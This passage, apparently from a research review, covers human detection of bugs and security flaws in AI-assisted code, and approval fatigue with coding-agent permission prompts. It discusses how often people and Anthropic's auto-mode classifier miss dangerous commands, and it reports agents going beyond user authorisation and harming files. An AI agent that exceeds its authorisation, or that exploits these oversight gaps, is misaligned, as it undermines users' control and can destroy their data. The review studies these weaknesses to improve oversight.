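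The study's percentages imply that only 14 of the 48 planted issues were functional bugs, and that the rest concerned documentation, structure and other aspects of maintainability. The median of 50% therefore mostly measures how well developers notice maintainability problems.

Developers who received the complete review kept nearly all of its comments. Every comment was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have rejected false ones. Developers with the review took no less time than those who worked alone. The researchers suggest that reading and verifying the comments used up any time the comments saved.

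AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then. Yang and colleagues found that the best agent identified 47.7% of known bugs in February 2026 and 71.9% in July, counting its top five comments on each change. Those bugs came from different code, so the figures aren't comparable with ChatGPT's 42%, but they suggest that a developer relying on an AI review today would miss fewer bugs than one in 2024. Developers may still look mainly where the AI has already looked, which would matter most in private company code, where the agents' performance fell by as much as a quarter.

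### Paid reviewers at OpenAI

A good AI review can raise the quality of a person's review, according to an OpenAI experiment reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Paid contractors wrote critiques of Python code that ChatGPT had produced. Other contractors had added subtle bugs to some of ChatGPT's answers. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer.

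The contractors still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, or than CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. The bugs were meant to be hard to find, and the people who inserted them had instructions to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. This put the AI critics at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they did better. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did poorly mainly because their reviews were short, then because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough, and then because the bugs were difficult. They thought some people could surely beat the models, but considered these contractors typical of those who rated ChatGPT's answers.

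The contractors' critiques, however, contained many fewer trivial complaints and imaginary bugs than the models' did. On code with bugs that people had found earlier, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working without them, and raised fewer spurious problems than CriticGPT alone.

A difference in the quality of the AI reviews may explain why this result seems to conflict with the one from Tufano and colleagues. CriticGPT found many problems that the contractors would have missed. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, ChatGPT's review contained fewer of the planted issues than developers typically found unaided, so it had less to add. Neither result transfers easily to reviewing a coding agent's work. The OpenAI contractors saw short, self-contained answers, and OpenAI later said CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and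 was unsuitable for practical deployment.

### How far reviewers agree

In the same experiment, contractors agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug when they had a description of that bug. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for ordinary faulty answers with no known bug to refer to.

Severity is also hard to agree on. The two developers who rated issues for Tufano and colleagues used a scale from 1 (the author could leave the issue alone) to 3 (the issue should block approval). Their weighted kappa was 0.315, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They gave opposite extremes to only 5% of issues, so most of their disagreements were between neighbouring grades. But even a one-grade difference can affect whether a change is approved.

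When the faults aren't known in advance, a single reviewer's approval partly depends on who the reviewer is. A second reviewer may not help much. OpenAI had contractors recheck answers that an earlier contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. Without an AI critique, the second contractor gave only 6% of the answers a poor rating. With a critique that described a possible problem, contractors substantially lowered the rating of 24%. The two groups of answers weren't equivalent, because the second included only answers the AI critic had flagged, but the critic evidently found problems that people had missed.

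### Baselines from before AI

The number of bugs reviewers caught before AI systems wrote much code would be a useful comparison. Tufano and colleagues list nine earlier controlled experiments on code review, most of which compared one way of presenting code with another. In the largest that recruited practitioners, Fregnan and colleagues had 106 people review changes spread over several files, and found that reviewers were more likely to notice a bug in a file that came early in the list. Spadini and colleagues showed some of their 85 participants other people's comments, which helped them find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Hanam and colleagues gave 11 people a tool that traced the effects of a change, and they found more bugs in less time.

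If file order alone can change what reviewers find, there is no standard human detection rate to use as a baseline. For small programs, the reviews done without AI help in the Tufano experiment are a reasonable substitute, since those programs were largely written by people.

The headline figures from the newer experiments (39%, 49% and 50%) are close together, but the experimenters' choice of bugs probably explains much of the similarity. A bug that everyone or no one finds is of little use for comparing conditions, so researchers tend to avoid both kinds. Tufano and colleagues left out issues that would be very easy to spot, and Kaufman and Murali discarded assertions that were logically trivial. Real code contains plenty of bugs of both kinds, so these figures don't establish that people catch a little under half of all bugs.

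### Comparing AI-written with human-written code

None of these experiments measured whether people catch fewer bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code, and a well-matched comparison may not exist yet. The 39% from *Looks Fine to Me* and the 50% from the Tufano experiment aren't directly comparable, because the two studies had different participants, programs, bugs and criteria for counting a bug as caught.

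The hardest part of comparing how well reviewers find faults in human-written and AI-generated code is matching the faults. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code by human developers with code by three AI models. The AI-generated code was generally simpler and more repetitive, with more unused elements and leftover debugging code, and it contained more high-risk security flaws. The human-written code was more complex and had a higher concentration of maintainability problems. If reviewers caught more faults in one set, the reason could be that its faults were easier to see.

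Researchers could avoid this problem by planting the same fault in human-written and agent-written code. A developer and an agent would each write the online shop's invoice function from the same brief, and the researchers would make both versions show the wrong total on invoices from before a tax change. Any difference in detection would then come from the surrounding code, for instance because tidy formatting puts reviewers at ease. This design can't show whether an agent's own mistakes are harder to find, since the researchers chose the mistake. To test that, they would need bugs that developers and agents introduced themselves, and they would have to report results separately by bug type and severity.

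If participants know which code came from an agent, they may change how carefully they read, regardless of the code itself. A fair experiment would label some AI-written code as human-written and some human-written code as AI-written, to separate the effect of the label from that of the code. It would also include bug-free changes from both sources to measure false alarms.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of bugs in human-written code and 40% in AI-written code. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 390 independent attempts to find a bug in each kind of code. *Looks Fine to Me* had 71 attempts to find silent defects in total, and these weren't independent because they came in pairs from the same people. The experiment would also have to include many different bugs.

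## How often reviewers notice security flaws

Code with a security flaw often does everything its users asked for, as the online shop's invoice function does even though it lacks an ownership check. The flaw is often a missing line, so a reviewer can read every line of the diff and find nothing wrong.

### A function that trusts its caller

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, offered software engineers a task that invites this kind of flaw. The engineers had to build a function that lets people update their profiles on a website. The user's browser or app (the client) sends the function a user ID, a display name and a short biography. A simple version might look like this:

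```
def update_profile(request):
    data = request.json
    user = find_user(data["user_id"])
    user.display_name = data["display_name"]
    user.bio = data["bio"]
    save(user)
    return {"status": "success"}
```

Suppose Alice's user ID is 123. When she edits her biography, her client sends 123 with the new text, and the function updates her profile. But Ben, who has his own account, can change the ID in his request to 123. The function then overwrites Alice's biography with Ben's text.

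To see the flaw, a reviewer has to ask who supplies the user ID, what would happen if that person supplied somebody else's, and whether anything checks the ID against the logged-in account. The server normally keeps its own record of that account, called a session. A safe version takes the ID from the session and ignores the one in the request.

Whether the function is safe may depend on code outside the diff. Another part of the program may already block people who haven't logged in. That could reassure a reviewer, but it wouldn't protect Alice, because Ben has logged in. If another part of the program compares the two IDs, the function is safe and an objection would be a false alarm.

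Reviewers can't find this flaw by comparing the code with its requirements, as they can with many functional bugs, because the engineers' brief didn't specify who may change which profile. The engineers were only invited to include any validation they considered appropriate.

### Flaws with and without a familiar look

Experiments from before AI systems wrote much code suggest that reviewers find a flaw more easily when it resembles a textbook example. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 people, mostly software developers, review a Java change for managing employees' holidays. Each saw one of two versions, chosen at random. Both failed to check what users typed in.

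In one version, the code pasted an employee ID directly into a database command, so an attacker could enter a fragment of database code instead of an ID and change what the command did. This attack, SQL injection, appears in textbooks and even in popular culture. In the other version, the code accepted an amount without checking its limits, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative number. Both flaws have essentially the same remedy, which is to check the input before using it, but only the first version contained a line that many developers have learned to distrust.

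Participants were much more likely to notice the SQL flaw. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Many who had missed the flaw then found it, but 60 of the 146 (41%) never did, even though they had fewer than 150 lines to search.

This design can't isolate the effect of the warning because everyone received it. Some reviewers might have found the flaw on a second reading without the warning.

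### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

A year later, Braz and colleagues randomly assigned security instructions to reviewers in the experiment described earlier, which involved the log-file leak and the weak password method MD5. One group heard nothing about security. A second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and received a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same instruction and a checklist. One checklist had 22 items adapted from a guide by the security foundation OWASP, and the other had only the seven items relevant to this change.

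| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the leak | Found the weak password method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Instructed reviewers were about three times as likely as uninstructed reviewers to find a vulnerability. Eight of the 33 uninstructed reviewers found at least one flaw (24%), compared with 84 of the 117 in the other groups (72%). The paper describes instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find one, but that figure is a ratio of odds (84:33 against 8:25), not of probabilities.

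Even so, adding a sentence of instruction is one of the easiest changes to make to a review process. The instruction probably worked by directing reviewers' attention rather than by making them readier to object, since they got credit only for identifying the particular flaw. It may also have raised the false alarm rate, which this experiment couldn't measure.

The reviewers' own explanations fit this interpretation. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the leak most often said they had focused on something other than security. One had been considering the code's structure and readability, but suspected they would have missed the leak anyway. The only uninstructed reviewer who found the leak worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this exact mistake.

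Reviewers who missed MD5 more often blamed a lack of knowledge, which an instruction to look for security issues can't fix. Lack of knowledge was still the most common reason for missing MD5 among reviewers who received that instruction. Others assumed that somebody else would deal with security. One uninstructed reviewer wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

Most reviewers may not think of security until somebody mentions it. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 people, mostly experienced developers, which issues they focused on during code review. Only nine named security, although 105 worked on software where security mattered. When then asked about security, 111 said they always considered it.

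### Why the checklists added so little

Neither checklist group did significantly better than the group given only the instruction, even though both checklists included items about the two planted flaws. The researchers had also made the shorter checklist unrealistically good, since in ordinary work nobody knows in advance which items will matter. Of the 76 people who received a checklist, 32 said it had helped them.

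A checklist can lead a reviewer to recheck the right line, but the reviewer may still not recognize the flaw. Some participants found a flaw after a checklist item prompted them to recheck the code. But one who had a checklist still thought MD5 was a good choice, because they didn't know that attackers could break it. A few others read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it.

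The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. For the weak password method, the Wilson interval is 46% to 74% with the instruction alone and 53% to 80% with the shorter checklist. The experiment also had no group that received a checklist without the instruction. A checklist might help reviewers at a company that never mentions security to them, simply by raising the subject.

### More reviewers

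Another possible remedy is to have more people review the same code. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) examined manual reviews of web applications with SQL injection flaws. These reviews focused on security from the start, but Braz and colleagues describe their effectiveness as relatively low. In their later paper, they cite the same study to support the point that finding one vulnerability may take several reviewers, which can make manual review expensive and impractical.

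For the log leak, this calculation depends heavily on whether reviewers are instructed. If one instructed reviewer has a 46% chance of finding the leak, two who work separately have a 71% chance that at least one finds it, and three have an 85% chance. If each uninstructed reviewer has a 3% chance, it would take about 20 of them to match one instructed reviewer. At 15%, the upper end of the confidence interval for the uninstructed rate, it would take about four.

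These figures assume that reviewers are like people picked at random from the experiment's participants. Members of one team may share the same training and the same gaps in knowledge, so adding a colleague would help less than the figures suggest. A team that asks two people to review every change might gain more by asking one of them to look specifically for security problems.

### Fourteen sessions with a coding agent

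The profile task came with no such instruction. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could build the profile function, set up a new project, or repair a function that sometimes put uploaded files in the wrong user's folder, and one person did all three.

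Only two of the 14 participants caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned, and only one of them found it by examining the code. That participant noticed at once that the agent's profile function took the user ID from the request, and explained that "there is no check for that, so any user can update the profile." The other repaired the upload function and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent mentioned attacks that overwhelm a server with traffic, which he admitted he hadn't considered.

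Two in 14 can't be treated as a detection rate because the researchers hadn't planted a flaw for all participants to find, participants worked on different tasks, and the agent wrote different code for each of them. Six people built the profile function, but the paper doesn't report how many of the six versions trusted the client's ID. It also doesn't separate participants who looked for security problems and missed them from those who never looked. This matters because telling people to look might help the second group much more than the first.

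The preceding interview had asked participants about security at length, and some had described the relevant kinds of vulnerability. Yet according to the paper's main account, none of them mentioned security in their first request to the agent. (One passage gives the number who didn't mention it as 12 of 14.) Discussing security seems to have been a much weaker prompt than an instruction to look for flaws in a particular piece of code, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

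The setting may have contributed too. Sessions lasted 45 to 60 minutes and the interviews took an average of 35, which left little time for the coding. One engineer was satisfied with the agent's code for the research but said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it at work.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants shift security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. If so, the low detection rates of reviewers who aren't looking for security flaws become more worrying, because reviewers would have to catch flaws that developers used to avoid while writing the code. The sessions are consistent with this shift, but the researchers didn't watch anyone code without an agent, so their evidence of a change comes from what engineers said about their habits. Those accounts differed. One engineer said he had become lazy and no longer read line by line, while others said they had learned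 about security from the agent's suggestions.

The paper also reports that experience didn't reliably predict who caught problems. With only two successes, the study could hardly have found a pattern.

### What insecure submissions show

Other experiments measure the security of code that people write with an AI assistant. Researchers check the code that participants submit for flaws. An insecure submission doesn't establish that anyone missed a flaw during review. The developer may have written the flaw without the assistant's help, accepted the assistant's code without reading it, or read the code and overlooked the flaw. Some developers notice a problem and leave it. The final code can look the same in all these cases.

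In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to complete two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without any AI. The tasks involved security programming interfaces, which give developers ready-made functions for purposes such as encrypted communication. One program had to connect securely to a server, and the other had to count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox with that user's permission. The researchers told participants that their solutions would be evaluated for both correctness and security.

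On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. But none of the solutions the researchers checked was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

That result depends on a strict standard, under which one misuse made a solution insecure. On the connection task, omitting one check was enough to fail, and all 44 developers omitted it. When a program connects to a server, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and the program should check that the certificate names the server it meant to reach. Otherwise an attacker with a certificate for a different site can intercept the connection. Only three developers wrote code that accepted every certificate. The programming interface rejects untrusted certificates by default, but developers have to add the name check themselves.

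Copilot had similar difficulty with missing checks when the researchers reopened 38 participants' saved conversations and asked it to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code used or allowed an outdated encryption standard, but added the missing name check in only 42% of cases. In 45% of the remaining cases, it gave relevant advice without adding the check. On the Gmail task, it didn't mention several missing protections. Copilot was running GPT-4o, so current models may do considerably better.

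One participant made a similar request during the experiment. Copilot recommended storing credentials more securely, but the participant left the task without changing anything. His submission counts as insecure, but he may have noticed the problem, since the advice was on his screen.

### Where an assistant helps

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 159 developers, some of them freelancers. Participants built part of a website where users register, log in, and keep a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security. They scored each of the 138 working solutions from 0 to 5, with one point for each type of flaw it avoided.

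The average was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences weren't statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons, although the gap between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065), so a modest benefit from the assistant is still possible. More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code, but people who reported security experience did no better than those without it.

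The averages conceal large differences between types of flaw:

| Share of working solutions with each flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Script injection | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input checking | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Forged requests | 96% | 93% | 96% |

With script injection, a page runs a user's input as part of the program. With a forged request, another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a command, such as deleting a link, and the program carries it out without checking that the user intended it.

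Password storage improved most with Gemini. This is a familiar problem with standard remedies, and several participants said Gemini had helped them choose one. Almost every solution in all three groups was vulnerable to forged requests. Only four participants reported doing anything to prevent them, and nobody reported finding it difficult, so most probably never considered the problem.

This may also explain why instructions seem to work better in some studies than in others. Braz and colleagues describe two experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 40 computer science students had to build password storage. None of the students whose task description didn't mention security stored passwords securely, while 12 of those explicitly told to do so achieved some level of security. These students knew the goal and could look up how to reach it. A general request to write secure code helps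 developers less if they have never heard of the attack they need to prevent.

Security reminders can also change what developers accept from an assistant. Serafini and colleagues (2025) gave developers manipulated ChatGPT answers that contained insecure code. According to Bappy and colleagues, participants often trusted suggestions such as using MD5, but security prompts and guidelines reduced their use of insecure code. This experiment is closer to code review than the Gemini study because the researchers controlled the flawed code that participants saw.

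### Confidence in insecure code

Much of the worry that AI help makes developers overconfident about security comes from an experiment by Perry and colleagues, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023). Its 47 participants, a mix of students and professionals, worked on security-related tasks in three programming languages. Those who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's early Codex model wrote less secure code than those who couldn't, and were more likely to overestimate how secure their code was.

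Other experiments haven't consistently reproduced the harm to security that Perry and colleagues found with an early model. Two of them are summarised by Jost and colleagues. Sandoval and colleagues, in the same year as Perry and colleagues, found that students with a Codex assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one. Asare and colleagues (2024) found that Copilot users wrote more secure code on a harder problem, with no effect on an easier one. Neither of the 2026 experiments found a significant effect on security in either direction. These results make Perry and colleagues' finding a poor guide to AI assistants in general, but they don't refute it, because the participants, tasks and assistants all differed.

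The evidence for overconfidence is stronger, but the newer studies don't link it to AI. Mousavi and colleagues asked developers after each task whether they believed they had solved it securely. Developers agreed or strongly agreed in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and 31 of 44 without it. They said their solution was insecure in three cases with Copilot and eight without. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these self-assessments, though a study of this size could miss a moderate one. On the Gmail task, more than half of the developers without Copilot failed to produce fully working code, which may have lowered their confidence for reasons unrelated to security.

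In the Gemini study, participants rated the security of their own solutions at an average of 5.23 out of 7 without AI, 5.41 with the free version and 5.48 with the paid version. The researchers report no test of these small differences.

Developers can be confident in insecure code because they judge it against the attacks they know. Someone who has stored passwords properly and prevented SQL injection may feel that the work is done and have no reason to look for a check they have never heard of. One participant even gave their lack of knowledge as a reason for trusting Gemini's code, saying they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations to know if the code provided is insecure."

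## What happens when people approve many requests in a row

In the experiments so far, each person judged only a few pieces of code. A developer working with a coding agent may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, nearly all for harmless actions. People who answer so many requests may stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue.

### What prompts ask and what logs record

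When the online shop's agent asks to install its PDF library, the developer can approve the command once, reject it, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default before running commands or modifying files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts with an automated check in new sessions for many of its customers.

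Other coding agents ask people to approve different things. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin asks for approval of a plan and later of the finished pull request. OpenAI's Codex can ask to act outside the restricted area it normally works in. The same job might therefore require two decisions with one agent and 60 with another, so approval rates from different products aren't comparable.

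A log can record each request, the answer and the time between them. It can't record a decision about actions that a rule already permits, because the developer isn't asked about them. Anthropic has also published figures on the rules in users' settings, the mode sessions start in, and how often users interrupt the agent. None of this shows whether anyone read a request. A developer who approves a request after half a second probably hasn't read it, but a long delay doesn't show that they have.

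Even a careful reader may learn little from an approval prompt, because it usually shows a command, not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Of the study's 290 reports of harm to users' files, 105 involved a weakness in user review. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear (some reports fit both descriptions). Because the reports cover only cases where harm occurred, they can't show how often prompts prevented it.

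### One dangerous command per session

The best direct evidence of inattention comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

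The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%, Wilson interval 12% to 16%). Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in its "auto mode", an AI model that decides whether an action can run without the user's approval. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

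Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the other two counts can be calculated from the totals. Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier flagged would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Some commands were probably harder than others for both the testers and the classifier. However, a person who saw only the few requests that a classifier had let through or couldn't decide on might read them more carefully than these testers did.

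Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

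The decline also explains only a small part of the misses. If testers had blocked 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and most of the 910 misses would still have happened. So most testers either weren't reading closely even near the beginning or didn't recognise the danger. A comparison group warned to look for danger in the same commands could have distinguished between these explanations.

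### How far the result reaches

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82.2% of the 107 software practitioners surveyed said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Some testers may have approved the command because they assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used, and a few especially subtle or obvious ones could have changed the rate considerably.

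The experiment measured how people respond to commands, so the 13.6% isn't a detection rate for faulty code. Someone who clicks through prompts may still read the finished diff line by line. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

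Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected ordinary requests (their false alarm rate), so nobody can calculate their d′. If that rate was 3%, d′ would be about 0.8, and the testers' main problem would be a strong tendency to approve. At 13.6%, d′ would be zero, and their few catches would be no better than chance.

Anthropic had published error rates for an earlier version of the classifier in March 2026, based on different data. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approved every action.

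By August, Anthropic was using the tester study to justify making auto mode the default for many customers. Anthropic chose the commands, the setting and the comparison, though its use of the study doesn't make the counts wrong. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that constantly asking people to click "OK" won't keep them safe, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

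### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's August post also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic treats this as a sign that many users click by reflex. But a high approval rate alone doesn't show this, because if 1% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

Suppose a developer answers 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and rejects 30. Her approval rate is 97% whether those 30 include all ten harmful requests or none of them. Researchers can distinguish these cases only with something like the planted command, where they know the right answer.

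Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in March. If that is comparable with the later figure of 97%, the share of rejected requests fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have made fewer objectionable requests. New users and new permission rules could also have changed the rate.

Users reject far more of the agent's plans (39%), so they don't approve everything. Some of the difference may arise because they pay more attention to plans, but they also have more reasons to reject one. The developer at the online shop might reject a safe plan because she would rather email invoices than offer downloads. She would find much less to disagree with in a request to run the shop's tests.

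Records of actual harm are more informative, though imperfect. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their projects and habits. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

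### Standing permissions

Many users avoid prompts by giving permission in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because an agent that can run any Python program can do almost anything the user can, including deleting files.

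62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only requests that still reached a person, and users who had stopped checking may contribute little to it. A developer who allows routine commands by rule and answers prompts only for unusual ones could have a lower approval rate than a colleague who approves every prompt.

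Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful with the rest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

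Another 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions, by about 20 percentage points. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action.

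Writing rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk, although Yan didn't test this explanation. Some participants joined late and went into the rules group without random assignment. Not all the excessive actions were dangerous. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group approved.

### Why people might catch less over time

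Two known psychological effects could contribute to the decline in Anthropic's study. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour than during it. The factory inspectors described earlier are another example.

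The second is the rare-target effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are uncommon. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found this in searches designed to resemble airport baggage screening. The effect doesn't require a long time on the task, so it might help explain why testers blocked so few dangerous commands even early in a session. Many developers already expect almost every prompt to be harmless.

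The rarity of dangerous requests could also cause a decline over a session, because each harmless prompt gives people more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Anthropic's study can't separate the two effects, since every tester saw just one dangerous command. Researchers could separate them by varying the share of dangerous requests while keeping the number of prompts the same, and by giving some participants rest breaks. Distraction is another possible cause, since the testers were trying to get coding work done.

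In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Becoming less careful over months of use is different from tiring within one session. Wu and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future research, that scrutiny falls as prompts accumulate in a session.

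### When harmful requests are common

People did much better in an experiment where half of the requests were unsafe. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an agent doing office work. In one scenario, a user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file it had filled with raw invoice records several steps earlier. The recipient and file name looked fine, so only someone who knew what had gone into the file could see the problem.

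Each volunteer used one of four displays. The d′ values below are estimates based on the group averages:

| Display | Unsafe requests denied | Safe requests denied | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full history | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
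| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

With more information, volunteers got better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones and also objected more readily. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The extra information in both took time to read. At these median speeds, 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 64 minutes with the full history. Few developers would accept an extra half hour or more of prompts a day, especially if nearly all of them were harmless.

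Even with the short description, volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests, about three times the rate in Anthropic's study, where the danger was supposed to be clear from the command itself. The volunteers had only 12 requests to judge and no other work to do, and they soon had reason to expect unsafe ones. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions mattered most, but together they suggest that people can judge requests much better than they do when prompts interrupt their work all day.

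### Approving less and interrupting more

Developers can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found signs that users move towards this as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

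Anthropic suggests that experienced users interrupt the agent more because they have changed how they supervise. If they had stopped supervising, they would probably interrupt less. A new user can correct the agent by rejecting its next request, while someone who has turned off the approval prompts has to interrupt it. The company also notes other possible reasons, such as experienced users taking on harder tasks.

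Interruptions nearly doubled, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted, so the increase can look large or small depending on how one describes it. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that these users don't intervene much more often.

Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. More had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

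Interrupting works well when the agent is writing the wrong function, because the developer can undo the edits, but it may come too late if the agent has deleted a database. Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its customers' systems, though an AI model classified the actions and the sample wasn't limited to coding. If a tool could identify irreversible actions reliably, it could ask for approval of roughly one action in 125 and let the user watch the rest. The user would have more time to review each request, but Yan's experiment is a reason to test whether people would use that time.

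## What eye tracking shows about reading AI-labelled code

An eye tracker records where on the screen a person is looking, which a log of approvals does not. Several research groups have used them to test whether people read code differently when they believe AI wrote it.

### From eye movements to attention

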